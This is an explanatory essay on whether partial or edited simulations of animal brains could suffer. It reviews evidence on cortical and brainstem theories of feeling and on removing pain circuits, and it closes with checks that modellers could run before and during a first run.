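Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has, on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. They based the model on brain scans, which show bundles of fibres but not individual synapses. To save memory, the program can recalculate synapses from a fixed rule instead of storing them. A wiring map measured in a real brain would be much harder to compress this way, because no short rule would reproduce it.

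By Arkhipov's figures, the whole mouse brain has about seven times as many neurons as the cortex. Most of the neurons outside the cortex are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, and people born without a cerebellum are conscious. The number of missing neurons is therefore a poor measure of how much a cortex-only model has lost. The dispute is mostly about the brainstem, which contains relatively few of the missing neurons.

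Mapping the wiring will take much longer than the computing. Researchers have mapped one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in detail, and the whole brain is more than 400 cubic millimetres. By January 2025, people had proofread about 1,700 axons in that mapped volume, which contains an estimated 120,000 neurons. An Allen Institute project aims to image up to ten cubic millimetres in five years with two electron microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging the whole brain in the same time would take 40 to 50 microscopes, and proofreading costs far more than imaging.

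Recording the activity of the whole brain is harder still. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can distinguish single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres, roughly the depth of the cortex. Electrodes reach deeper but pick up at most a few thousand neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record every neuron in a mouse, so modellers will have to infer how deep neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. Modellers will probably be able to check a model's cortex long before they can check its brainstem.

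Even a cortex model that matches recordings in many ways can be wrong in others. In 2020, Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute published a model of part of the mouse visual cortex that reproduced many features of recordings from living mice, including average firing rates. Three years later, researchers found that the pattern of electrical currents in the model was wrong, and they had to adjust the connections and add feedback from other areas to improve the pattern.

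### Cortex or brainstem

The best evidence for the cortical view comes from people with brain damage. Someone who loses part of the primary visual cortex may insist that they see nothing in the affected part of their visual field, yet point to a light there more accurately than they would by guessing. Their eyes still send signals to the upper brainstem, which can help guide the hand. So activity outside the damaged cortex can control behaviour without any experience that the person can report.

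The brainstem also keeps the cortex awake, and damage to its upper part can cause a coma. On the cortical view, the brainstem supports feeling without producing it, much as a power cable keeps a computer running without doing the computing.

The neuroscientist Björn Merker argued the opposite in 2007. An animal has to combine information about what it needs, what is around it and what it could do next. Merker argued that the upper brainstem combines this information, and that doing so is enough for a basic form of consciousness. In his view, the cortex adds detail to what the animal experiences.

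Jaak Panksepp reached a similar view by electrically stimulating animals' brains. He argued that structures deep below the cortex produce the basic emotions, because stimulating them reliably triggers behaviour such as rage, fear and play. Animals will also work to switch some of this stimulation on or off. Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist who built on Panksepp's work, thinks feeling is the most basic kind of consciousness and arises in the upper brainstem. He points out that a small injury there can abolish consciousness, while people can remain conscious after surgeons remove large areas of their cortex.

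The evidence from comas doesn't favour either side, because an injury to a power cable would have the same effect. Panksepp's experiments are more informative, but most of the animals had an intact cortex that the stimulation could also have affected. The evidence from damaged visual cortex has a gap too. It suggests that seeing requires cortex, which Solms can accept while maintaining that fear or distress does not. For suffering, the second question is the important one, and it is harder to test because people can't easily report a feeling that never reaches their cortex. (Key's argument that fish don't feel pain also depends on the cortical view.)

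### Animals and children without a cortex

If the brainstem view is right, an animal should still have feelings after losing its cortex. In the late nineteenth century, Friedrich Goltz removed nearly all of a dog's cortex and kept the dog alive. It walked, slept and woke, and it snarled when handled roughly, though it seemed to learn very little. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth eat, groom and play with other rats. Panksepp asked students to watch pairs of rats and pick out the normal one. Most picked the rat without a cortex, apparently because it was livelier.

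Rats whose cortex was removed soon after birth still play, which shows how much behaviour the rest of the brain can produce but doesn't establish that the rats feel anything while playing. Panksepp thought play was a sign of joy. Someone who thinks feeling depends on the cortex can say that these rats played without joy, and no test of their behaviour would obviously prove that wrong. The remaining brain can also reorganise after an operation on a newborn, so these rats may do better than a model built without a cortex.

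Children with hydranencephaly are born with fluid in place of most of their cortex, often because of a stroke before birth. In 1999, Alan Shewmon and colleagues described four children with almost no cortex who could tell familiar people from strangers, enjoyed particular music and learned simple associations. Merker later spent a week with five families of children with the condition. He described children who smiled and laughed when pleased, and cried and arched their backs when not.

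The main weakness of this evidence is that most of these children have some cortex left, and even a small remnant might support some experience. Merker replied that the children's abilities don't match the cortex they have left. Many hear well without the cortex for hearing, while their sight is often poor even though some of the cortex for vision remains. The observers also knew the diagnosis and had come to look for signs of awareness. Parents may read more into a smile than a stranger would, and even a healthy newborn's smile can be a reflex.

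Still, if such a child cried after an injury, a doctor would be wrong to withhold pain relief because of a theory about the cortex. The chance that the child feels pain is far too high. There is less reason for caution with a simulated brainstem, because the simulation may be inaccurate and digital models may not feel at all. But the evidence from these children is a reason not to treat the simulated brainstem only as support for the cortex.

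### Cortex cut off from everything else

In 2020, the philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini asked whether there could be "islands of awareness", meaning experiences in brain tissue that receives nothing from the senses and can't move anything, so nobody outside could observe them. A simulated cortex without a body would be such an island if it felt anything.

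Hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy, produces the closest living parallel to a simulated cortex. Surgeons cut the connections between a diseased half of the cortex and the rest of the brain but leave that half in the skull with its blood supply. The patient remains conscious with the other half but can't report anything about the isolated one.

Brain scans of isolated hemispheres suggest that some normal activity survives. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) examined the default-mode network, a set of regions that becomes more active when people daydream or remember. In eight isolated hemispheres with enough intact tissue to analyse, activity in these regions still rose and fell together as it does in healthy people, but the network's usual opposition to other regions was weaker. *Complete hemispherotomy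 leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study of two children, found a pattern closer to that of patients with minimal consciousness.

But the same networks can persist under general anaesthesia and in deep sleep. Bauer and colleagues consider the default-mode network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness.

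Electrical recordings suggest the opposite. In *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025) compared recordings taken while ten children were awake, before and after surgery that isolated a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large part of one in the other three. After surgery, large slow waves, fewer than two a second, dominated the isolated cortex. The balance between its slow and fast activity matched that of healthy children in deep sleep, while activity on the connected side still resembled wakefulness.

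The connected side had also lost its links to the other hemisphere but did not slow down, so the slowing seems to come from losing input from below the cortex. The slowing appeared in recordings made between about seven months and three years after the operation, which suggests that isolated cortex enters a sleep-like state and stays in it.

Colombo and colleagues conclude that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced, but they advise caution. Slow waves don't always mean unconsciousness. People woken from non-REM sleep, which has slow waves, report dreams between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the study. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have strong slow waves while plainly awake. Electrodes on the scalp can also miss a small patch of cortex behaving differently. All ten children also had a diseased hemisphere whose activity already slightly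 resembled drowsiness before surgery.

Isolated cortex sleeps, but that does not make a cortex-only model safe. Modellers often want their cortex to look awake, and they supply artificial input until it does. The later Blue Brain model, for example, uses random input to stand in for the missing parts of the brain. On the cortical view, such input could remove the sleep-like slow waves that make an isolated hemisphere unlikely to feel. A model with slow waves throughout would be less worrying than one tuned to resemble an alert mouse.

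If a simulated mouse cortex feels anything, its experience might be painful, neutral or dreamlike. It has no injured body, but evidence from amputations and strokes shows that missing input can cause pain as well as prevent it. No one can ask the cortex what it feels, and it has no behaviour to observe.

### A direct test of two cortical theories

Researchers have tried to settle part of the dispute by getting rival theorists to agree in advance on which results would count against their theories. In April 2025, a large collaboration called the Cogitate Consortium published a test of this kind in *Nature*, comparing global workspace theory with integrated information theory.

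Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the front of the cortex plays a large part in this. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a physical system's power to affect itself as a whole, and its supporters expect the back of the cortex to matter most. Researchers showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity using three methods.

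Both theories' predictions were partly right. Parts of the back of the cortex stayed active for as long as the picture was visible, as integrated information theory predicted, but the researchers didn't find the lasting synchrony there that the theory also requires. The front of the cortex carried information about the kind of picture, as global workspace theory predicted, but little about some details people could plainly see. It also mostly lacked the burst of activity the theory predicts when a picture disappears.

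These results give engineers little help in identifying which circuits could produce suffering. The participants were looking at harmless pictures, so the results aren't direct evidence about pain or fear. The test also compared two theories that both emphasise the cortex, so a tie between them doesn't settle whether the brainstem can feel by itself.

Even a clear winner might not have helped, because the two theories disagree about consciousness in computers. A global workspace is a way of organising information that a program could implement. Supporters of integrated information theory argue that an ordinary computer has almost no consciousness whatever program it runs, because consciousness depends on the physical causes and effects in the hardware. If they are right, even a perfect simulation of the most conscious part of the cortex would feel almost nothing.

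### Mice with human tissue in place of a cortex

In September 2026, Kaganovsky and colleagues at Stanford University reported an experiment that raises the same uncertainty in living animals. They genetically altered mice so that about 98% of the cortex and hippocampus, a region important for memory, never developed, and called these mice apallial. Soon after the mice were born, the team filled the space in some of them with four human brain organoids and called these xenocortical mice.

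The human tissue grew and connected to the thalamus and other parts of the mouse brain. After three months, it made up about 92% of the cortical tissue in the seven animals the team measured. *Xenocortical mice* (Farahany and Seth, 2026) describes waves of activity that crossed the whole graft in about a tenth of a second. These waves resemble activity in the cortex of a human fetus midway through pregnancy more than the complex activity of an awake mouse. The paper compares the graft to an orchestra tuning up.

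Farahany and Seth therefore think there may well be nothing it is like to be a xenocortical mouse at this stage. But they add that these mice could plausibly be conscious already if the brainstem and other deep structures are enough for basic experience. The apallial mice could be too, for the same reason.

The behavioural tests don't decide between these possibilities. Xenocortical mice remembered which part of a maze they had just explored, and apallial mice did not, so the graft seems to do something useful. But Lavazza (2026), in *When sentience becomes a moving target*, points out that normal, apallial and xenocortical mice all pulled away from heat and touch in much the same way. Both views of consciousness predict this, since withdrawal can be a spinal reflex.

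The most troubling result is that xenocortical mice spent less time in the middle of a dark chamber than either normal or apallial mice did. Researchers usually take avoidance of open space as a sign of anxiety. If that is right here, an immature cortex may have left these mice worse off than having almost no cortex. But they could have kept to the edges for another reason, perhaps because they moved differently, and anxious behaviour doesn't prove that an animal feels anxious.

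Modellers could run into something similar if they attached a rough cortex to a working model of a mouse brainstem to make it more lifelike. The cortex might calm the brainstem circuits, or it might send them meaningless signals that trigger threat responses. Testing the brainstem model with and without the cortex would reveal a change in its activity, but the modellers would still have to decide whether the change was for the worse.

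Lavazza suggests that an altered animal might keep its capacity to suffer but lose the usual ways of showing it. This is even more likely with a partial brain model. A cortex-only model has nothing to move, and a brainstem-only model might cry out or flinch in ways its builders dismiss as reflexes.

### Which partial models could suffer

A brainstem-only model would also be comparatively small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that in humans, everything outside the cortex and cerebellum contains fewer than one billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Solms's view implies that such a model would need more care than a huge simulated cortex, but a laboratory might assume it needed less, especially if it built the model as a controller for a virtual body that needs little computing power.

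Some researchers take the middle position that experience needs both the cortex and the structures that keep it awake. This fits the hemispherotomy recordings fairly well but is harder to reconcile with the behaviour of children who have almost no cortex. The first three rows of the table assume that a digital model can feel if it reproduces the right activity accurately enough. The last two rows cover theories that reject this assumption for ordinary computers.

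| View | Cortex only | Brainstem only | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling arises in the cortex | Candidate if its activity resembles an awake cortex | Not a candidate | Candidate |
| Feeling arises in the brainstem | Not a candidate | Candidate | Candidate |
| Feeling needs both | Candidate only if artificial input does the brainstem's job | Not a candidate | Candidate |
| Integrated information theory | Practically ruled out | Practically ruled out | Practically ruled out |
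| Only living systems feel (Seth) | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |

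## Leaving the pain system out

As well as leaving out parts that are hard to build, modellers could deliberately leave out whatever makes pain hurt. Sandberg told Live Science that researchers might avoid causing pain by "leaving out pain systems from the simulations", and in a talk that Gizmodo reported, he proposed giving virtual mice virtual painkillers.

It is hard to know what to leave out of an emulation to prevent suffering. Silencing the nociceptors would stop ordinary pain from injuries and have little effect on most experiments, but other kinds of suffering would remain. Nobody has found a part of the brain whose removal reliably stops pain from being unpleasant. One man who lost the best-known candidate regions seems to feel pain more strongly than other people do.

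### What a virtual painkiller would do

A drug such as morphine acts on receptors throughout the body, so it also makes an animal drowsy, and it wears off within hours. In software, a modeller can set the output of chosen neurons to zero for as long as the program runs and leave every other neuron alone. Sandberg told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers could therefore be "way better than real painkillers", because "you literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain."

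According to the Ars Technica article, people who know enough to create a brain that can suffer should know enough to bypass its pain centres. That might be true if they had designed the brain, but an emulation is a copy, and people can copy a circuit without understanding it. The worm's modellers, for example, copy neurons whose function nobody knows. Sandberg wrote in a draft, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Ethics of brain emulation*, that "we do not (yet) have a good understanding of what suffering is".

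The phrase "pain centres" also suggests a simpler anatomy than animals have. Moayedi and Salomons (2016) describe Descartes's theory that a direct line runs from the skin to a pain centre in the brain, and that activating this line is necessary and sufficient for pain. If Descartes had been right, a modeller could prevent pain by cutting the line at any point.

### People born without pain

Nociceptors, the neurons that detect harmful stimuli, are the natural first thing to leave out. In mammals, many of them depend on Nav1.7, a channel in the cell membrane that lets in sodium and amplifies small rises in voltage until the cell spikes. People who inherit two broken copies of the gene for Nav1.7 feel no pain from birth. *Congenital Pain-Insensitivity Syndromes in Perioperative Anesthesia and Analgesic Target Identification* (Mckenzie, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that their touch and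 sense of where their limbs are may be normal. Many of them can't smell, because the smell neurons in the nose use the same channel.

Other mutations make Nav1.7 overactive and cause attacks of severe burning pain. Therefore, in a model with realistic ion channels, a wrong value for this channel could cause pain as easily as remove it.

Biologists disagree about how losing the channel stops pain. In one mouse experiment that Mckenzie and colleagues review, the nociceptors had trouble starting spikes. In another, they released less transmitter in the spinal cord, partly because of the body's own opioids. *A novel human pain insensitivity disorder caused by a point mutation* notes that naloxone, which blocks opioids, can partly reverse the painlessness in people and mice. People without the channel also have almost no nerve endings in the outer layer of their skin, according to *Defining the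 Functional Role of NaV1.7 in Human Nociception*.

So deleting Nav1.7 from a detailed mouse model might not reproduce what happens in these people. The model would probably lack the opioids, and its nociceptors would still have their endings. The model would also lose its sense of smell, which mice rely on heavily. Silencing the nociceptors avoids these problems, and it's the only option in a model built from integrate-and-fire neurons, which have no sodium channels. For the male fly's abdomen, this would mean setting the outputs of about 30 cells to zero.

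In real life, painlessness is dangerous. Children born unable to feel pain may bite their fingers and mouths and burn themselves, and *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* links the injuries to shorter lives. Mckenzie and colleagues cite a hospital series of 35 patients with a related condition, in which people can neither feel pain nor sweat. The patients underwent 358 procedures between 1990 and 2013, about ten each. A virtual animal would largely escape this danger, because its owner can restore a broken leg from a backup.

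Another reason people born without pain are an imperfect guide to an edited emulation is that their brains developed without signals from working nociceptors, whereas a scanned adult's brain developed with them. Mckenzie and colleagues describe an experiment showing that timing can matter a great deal. Deleting *Prdm12*, a gene that nociceptors need in order to form, impaired nociception when done in mouse embryos, but deleting it from mature nociceptors left most responses to pain intact. Silencing the cells outright, rather than deleting a gene, would stop their signals at any age, but the rest of the emulation would still be the brain of an animal that had been able to feel pain.

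### When the pain starts further in

Wheeler, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Case Report*, describe a 37-year-old woman with no working Nav1.7. She fractured her pelvis, probably during labour, and nobody noticed for two months because it didn't hurt. Bleeding had also put pressure on a nerve root in her lower back. Four months after the birth, she reported constant buzzing and electric shocks in both legs and a vice-like squeezing in her pelvis when she walked. She still had these symptoms six years later. She also began to describe headaches, which paracetamol relieved, and period pains.

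She may not mean what other people mean by pain. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions of pain are of limited value when they come from someone who had never felt it before, and she mostly reports numbness and tingling, with no burning. But she says that her hip hurts and that she suffers if she walks too far, and she sought treatment at a pain clinic. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* notes that the first published description of a person without pain, from 1932, also made an exception for headaches.

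Her case doesn't show what would happen if every nociceptor stopped firing, because she lacks one channel, and other nerve fibres may carry the signals. People who feel burning in a foot after a complete spinal cord injury are better evidence that pain can arise without any signal from the painful body part.

The same thing could happen in a model. In the earlier worked example, a relay neuron lost its inhibition. If its steady excitation comes from cells other than nociceptors, silencing the nociceptors won't stop it firing. The virtual painkiller would remove only the extra input that an injury adds, and the example involved no injury.

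### The cingulate cortex and the insula

Someone could instead leave nociception in place and try to remove its unpleasantness. Human brain scans suggest two targets: the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere, and the insula, folded inside the side of the brain. Both are part of the "pain matrix", a set of regions that reliably become more active when something hurts.

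Some brain injuries seem to separate the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness. In 1928, Schilder and Stengel described a patient who could tell sharp from dull anywhere on the body but didn't find painful stimuli unpleasant. Doctors call this pain asymbolia. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* counts only about 30 reported cases. The neurologist Norman Geschwind suggested that damage near the insula disconnects the limbic system, which is involved in emotion, from an area that registers touch and pain. In 1988, Berthier and colleagues described six stroke patients who fitted this idea, since they could identify a stimulus as painful but reacted to it very little.

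Surgeons have also tried to produce the separation deliberately. In a cingulotomy, they destroy a small area in or near the anterior cingulate cortex to treat pain that nothing else relieves. According to early reports from the 1950s and 1960s, patients still felt the pain but were less distressed by it.

This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015) point out in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* that most early cingulotomy studies had no proper control group. In a later study, most patients called their improvement mild and still had significant pain a year after surgery, though they dwelt on it less. Only two studies measured how a patient responded to painful heat or cold after the operation, and both found that the heat or cold felt more intense and more unpleasant than before. The strokes that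 damaged the insula in Berthier's patients often reached neighbouring areas too, and nobody has replicated the result. Damage to the back of the insula can even cause agonising pain.

Large injuries to the cingulate cortex and nearby motor areas can leave people indifferent to pain, but these people also hardly move or speak. A model in that condition might not suffer, but it wouldn't be much use as a model of an animal. An observer would also struggle to distinguish it from one that suffered and couldn't react.

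### A man who lost all three regions

Feinstein and colleagues tested a 55-year-old man known as Roger. When he was 28, a viral infection destroyed 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex, 90% of his insula and all of his amygdala. Scientists associate all three regions with pain's unpleasantness, so he should have been an ideal case of brain damage relieving pain. He has severe amnesia and can't smell or taste, but his intelligence and language are normal.

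On four days, Roger put a hand into circulating water at 0°C and kept it there for as long as he could stand. A curtain hid the tank, and he also did each test with warm water, without knowing which was coming. He rated either the strength of the pain or its unpleasantness throughout. The researchers repeated the instructions every 30 seconds because of his amnesia.

His ratings reached the top of the scale in three of the four cold tests and 8.7 out of 10 in the other. He pulled his hand out after 87 seconds on average, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men. His heart rate rose, and a rater who didn't know how cold the water was saw signs of pain in his face only during the cold tests. He also shouted, at one point "I want it out!" Feinstein and colleagues conclude that none of the three regions is necessary for the suffering in pain, and suggest that the regions may help regulate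 it. If so, deleting them could make pain worse.

Roger is only one person, and the men he was compared with were 29 years old on average, so his lower tolerance may have other causes. He does seem to suffer from pain, though. It's harder to say what would happen straight after the damage, because his brain had 27 years to reorganise before the tests. Feinstein and colleagues think it may well have reorganised, and argue that a region can't be necessary for pain if the brain can recover pain without it.

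That reasoning is sound for people. In an emulation whose synapses never change, a deletion has only its immediate effect, so removing the same regions might work better than it did in Roger. A more realistic emulation, with synapses that adapt, might gradually regain the ability to feel pain while its owners still assumed it felt none.

Feinstein and colleagues tried to find out which parts of Roger's brain produce his pain, but couldn't because he moved too much in the scanner. His brainstem and thalamus are largely intact, as the brainstem view of feeling would predict. Most of the cortical areas that process bodily sensation are also intact, so someone who holds the cortical view can explain his case too.

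### Pain matrix activity without pain

If brain scans showed where pain was felt, people who can't feel pain should lack the usual activity. In *The “pain matrix” in pain-free individuals*, Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016) scanned two people without working Nav1.7 and four people of similar age who could feel pain. Each received 24 one-second jabs to the back of the right hand from a tip 0.2 millimetres wide.

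The two groups rated the strength of the sensation almost equally, at 4.6 and 4.4 out of 10. The controls all called the jabs painful, with an average pain rating of 3.2, while the other two people felt no pain. Yet both of them had clear activity in the usual pain regions, so such activity isn't sufficient for pain. The team found no significant difference in activity between the groups, but with so few people, they could have missed a fairly large one.

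The pain matrix probably responds to anything that attracts attention. *Common brain activations for painful and non-painful aversive stimuli* cites a 2011 experiment by Mouraux and colleagues in which much of the activity depended on how striking a stimulus was, whether or not it hurt. A modeller who used human brain scans to decide what to delete from an emulation might therefore remove the animal's ability to notice a loud noise and leave its pain intact.

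Scans also average over a very large number of neurons. The cells that make pain unpleasant could be in these regions, mixed with others that respond to any striking event, and a scan wouldn't separate them.

### Silencing the unpleasantness in mice

Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2019) looked for such cells in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*. They fixed miniature microscopes to the heads of nine mice and recorded 3,397 active neurons in the basolateral amygdala, which helps mark things as good or bad. About 24% of the neurons responded to painful heat, painful cold or a pinprick. Many of these also responded to other unpleasant things, such as a bad smell or a puff of air in the face, but about 6% of all the neurons responded only to the painful stimuli.

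The team then engineered mice so that neurons active during pinpricks would make a receptor that silences the cell when a particular drug binds to it. Mice given the drug still pulled their paws away from a pinprick or a hot stimulus, but they attended to the paw less and tried to escape less often. On a track that was painfully hot at one end and painfully cold at the other, untreated mice soon learned to avoid both ends, while treated mice visited the ends more often and stayed longer.

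The treatment also worked on pain that persists after an injury. Six weeks after the researchers damaged a nerve in the leg, even a light touch bothered the mice. Silencing the cells that responded to light touch greatly reduced this reaction, although the paws still twitched too readily. In an emulation, silencing these cells would have an advantage over silencing the nociceptors, because it could reduce suffering from a fault in the spinal cord.

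Corder and colleagues thus come closest to what Sandberg has in mind, but it isn't certain that the mice suffered less, because mice can't report how bad something feels. The silenced cells might produce the unpleasantness, or they might only pass it on to the circuits that control licking and fleeing, in which case the mice would suffer as much as before but react less. The treated mice stopped learning to avoid the painful places, which makes the first explanation more likely but doesn't rule out the second.

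Human evidence on the amygdala's role in pain is contradictory. *Amygdala Plasticity and Pain* reports that the patient H.M. didn't find even the hottest test stimulus painful after surgeons removed most of his amygdala on both sides, along with nearby tissue. But Feinstein and colleagues note that he may also have had nerve damage in his limbs. Roger lost his whole amygdala and feels pain strongly. He could differ from the mice because he is a different species, or because the mice had only about an hour to adjust.

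Deleting the whole amygdala would also be cruder than silencing selected cells. The review *Pain Perception and Modulation* (2025) explains that another part of it, the central amygdala, can reduce pain as well as increase it. Its connections to the brainstem keep pain from hindering an animal in mortal danger. An emulation without an amygdala would lose this way of reducing pain.

More recent work suggests that the amygdala is only one of several places a modeller would have to edit. *Distinct parafascicular neuronal ensembles mediate the sensory and affective dimensions* (2026) reports experiments in a mouse model of trigeminal neuralgia, a severe facial pain. In the parafascicular nucleus, part of the thalamus, one group of cells was involved in nociception and another in the anxiety that accompanied the pain. The second group and an area of the brainstem excite each other in a loop that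 sustained the affective side of the pain. A modeller who silenced only the amygdala might leave this loop running.

The more circuits can make pain unpleasant, the less likely a modeller is to delete them all. Suppose there are three, each of which can do this without the other two, and the modeller has an 80% chance of correctly identifying each one. The chance of identifying all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%.

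### Shriver's livestock

The same question arises for farm animals on a far larger scale. In *Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (2009), the philosopher Adam Shriver argued that decades of campaigning had not stopped factory farming from growing, and that if people would not give it up, they should at least replace the animals with ones engineered to suffer less. He wanted to reduce the affective side of pain and keep the sensory side, so that the animals would still pull away from harm.

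Shriver relied mainly on studies of the anterior cingulate cortex. Rats with damage there still react to a painful stimulus but don't learn to avoid the place where they received it. Mice that lack certain enzymes important in this region withdraw their paws normally but don't become hypersensitive after an injury. Roger's case, published later, is a serious problem for the proposal, at least if the cingulate cortex does the same job in cattle as in people. The amygdala cells Corder described might be a better target, but farmers would need a heritable change that affected only those cells.

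Critics also object that a caged hen suffers from fear, frustration and boredom, which Shriver's change might not affect. Farmers might also treat such animals worse once they believed it no longer mattered. The philosopher Paul Thompson has discussed a similar case, in which blind hens seem to cope better with crowding than sighted ones. Breeding hens to be blind might therefore reduce suffering, but many people find the idea repugnant and think farmers should change the cages instead.

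The worry about worse treatment applies to emulations too. A laboratory that trusted its virtual painkiller might run experiments it would otherwise refuse, and a deletion that only partly worked could then increase the total suffering. The repugnance is less of a problem for emulations. Part of what seems wrong with blind hens is that the farmer could give them more room and chooses not to. A modeller who silences nociceptors as a precaution against unknown faults isn't usually avoiding a better remedy. The edit is also reversible, unlike blindness in a hen.

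David Pearce would go much further than Shriver. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* describes his aim to "eradicate suffering in all sentient life" through genetic engineering and nanotechnology. That would include fear and misery as well as pain, and would require knowing what causes each.

### Fear, hunger and the cost to science

Ars Technica reports that Sandberg worries not only about pain but also about emulations kept in extremely monotonous surroundings. Fear and hunger are probably more pressing for animals, and neither depends on nociceptors. Betley and colleagues showed in 2015 that activity in the hypothalamus's hunger neurons is itself aversive to mice, which learned to avoid flavours and places they associated with it. A virtual mouse with no nociceptors could still be stuck in a state of starvation.

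Removing the circuits for fear as well would be difficult. When Corder and colleagues silenced the amygdala's pain cells, the mice remained as anxious as before about the open arms of a raised maze. The fear of suffocation evidently arises outside the amygdala. In 2013, Justin Feinstein and others reported that three people with damage to the amygdala on both sides panicked when they breathed air containing 35% carbon dioxide, even though one of them had shown no fear of snakes, spiders or horror films.

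A zebrafish model that struggles because swimming doesn't move it forward would still struggle without nociceptors, the cells that detect injury, since it responds to what it sees. In the Doom project, the program stimulates the fly's dopamine cells directly, so silencing its nociceptors would have no effect.

Each further deletion also makes the model less like the animal. Silencing the nociceptors hardly matters to someone who studies vision or navigation, because these cells do very little in an uninjured animal. Silencing the amygdala's pain cells has a larger effect on behaviour. Corder's treated mice wandered into places hot enough to hurt, so a model edited in the same way would misrepresent how mice explore, learn from danger or weigh food against risk. The treatment also made sugar water more rewarding to mice that had never tasted it, which someone who wanted only to remove pain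 might not expect. If a modeller also removed the circuits for fear and hunger, little would remain to explain why the animal does anything.

For most emulations, it makes sense to silence the nociceptors by default and switch them on only when an experiment needs them. This has almost no downside and would prevent some accidents, such as when a modeller feeds random spikes to every sensory neuron. The model might still be able to suffer with its nociceptors silenced. Deleting central parts of the pain system is worth studying, but laboratories can't currently tell whether a deletion removes the suffering or only the signs of it.

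Virtual painkillers help least in research on pain itself. A laboratory that wants to test a new painkiller on an emulated mouse instead of a live one needs the circuits that make a live mouse suffer. If it deletes them, it cannot tell whether the drug works.

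## Checks before and during a first run

Modellers can't yet be confident of removing an emulation's capacity to suffer, but they can look for faults that might make it suffer, and can find some by inspecting the files before running anything. The table lists the main checks in order. Most of those marked "proposed" need no new technology, but no agreed standard requires them.

| When | Check | Status |
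|---|---|---|
| Before running | Compare the model's synapse signs with verified transmitters | Possible now for cells whose transmitter is known |
| Before running | List the omitted parts and what each one does | Some teams publish lists, though not with suffering in mind |
| Before running | List known aversive cells and their resting activity | Proposed |
| Before running | Test circuits in isolation | In use for pieces of cortex |
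| First run | Keep the first runs very short | Proposed |
| First run | Start in a simulated anaesthetic state | Exists for mouse and human brain models; proposed as a safeguard |
| First run | Stop automatically if aversive cells stay active | Proposed |
| Afterwards | Compare activity with recordings from the animal | In use |
| Afterwards | Compare responses to stimulation | In use for parts of the worm and the fly |

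### Reading the model before running it

Synapse signs are the easiest to check. A short script could find every neuron whose predicted transmitter differs from its verified one, which would have caught the APL error in Minnick and colleagues' fly model. The script would miss neurons whose transmitter nobody has verified, and neurons that release two transmitters with different effects, like the climbing neurons that help restrain the fly's nociceptors. A modeller could check these neurons by hand where they connect to cells that signal harm.

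Missing inhibition is harder to spot, but a modeller can add up the excitation and inhibition that each neuron could receive, then compare the left and right sides of the body. Most types of fly neuron have a copy on each side. If the left copy of a relay can receive 12 mV of excitation and 8 mV of inhibition, and the right copy can receive 12 mV of excitation but no inhibition, some inhibition is probably missing on the right. This comparison would not detect an omission that affects both sides.

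A modeller can also estimate whether a loop of neurons could keep itself active. Suppose each spike in a group of cells leads, through other cells, to g further spikes in the same group. The total number of spikes, including the first, is then 1 + g + g² + …, which equals 1/(1 − g) if g is below 1. The total is 2 at g = 0.5 and 10 at g = 0.9. If g is 1 or above, the activity continues until something else limits it. Because g depends on how close the cells are to their threshold, a loop that looks safe at rest can still be dangerous, like the one in Minnick and colleagues' network. The modeller should therefore repeat the estimate with the cells already close to firing.

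Several teams publish lists of what their models leave out. Eon Systems says its model largely lacks several things that change how a living fly responds, including mating, egg-laying and recent sensory history. The company wrote its list to explain the limits of the simulated fly's behaviour. A list meant to prevent suffering would also have to record whether each missing part normally starts or ends an aversive state. For a larval zebrafish, the glia that make it give up would be among the most important entries.

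A list of known aversive cells would be just as useful. For the male fly, it would include the roughly 30 nociceptors of the abdomen and the PPL1 dopamine neurons. It would give their normal activity at rest, how long they stay active after a stimulus, and what quiets them. Many entries would be blank because nobody has made the measurements. Even with an incomplete list, a modeller would know not to feed random spikes to the nociceptors.

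Biologists already test isolated circuits in real tissue. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (Destexhe, Goldman et al., 2025) describes experiments on slices of cortex that keep their layers but are cut off from the rest of the brain. Left alone, a slice alternates between activity and silence, much as cortex does in deep sleep. Noradrenaline and a drug that mimics acetylcholine make its activity resemble that of waking cortex. When researchers blocked fast inhibition, the slice's response to an electrical pulse became simpler, and a model with 2,500 neurons reproduced the change.

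A modeller could similarly test a virtual nociceptor together with its relay neuron and the cells that inhibit it. The relay should fire when the nociceptor does and stop afterwards. Few theories of consciousness imply that such a small circuit can feel, so the test carries almost no risk of suffering. But it can only find faults inside the circuit. The runaway loop in *Fly Rig Anatomy* spanned the smell pathway and the mushroom body, so someone who tested each separately could have missed it.

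### The first seconds

The first run of the whole model should be only long enough to reveal a fault. Some faults would appear almost at once, while others would take minutes or days.

| Simulated time | Fault that it could reveal |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | A relay neuron stuck at 51 spikes a second, which would fire about five times |
| 1 second | A loop that keeps firing after its input ends |
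| A few minutes | Alarm that doesn't fade, such as a worm's after a tap, or a fish's endless struggle |
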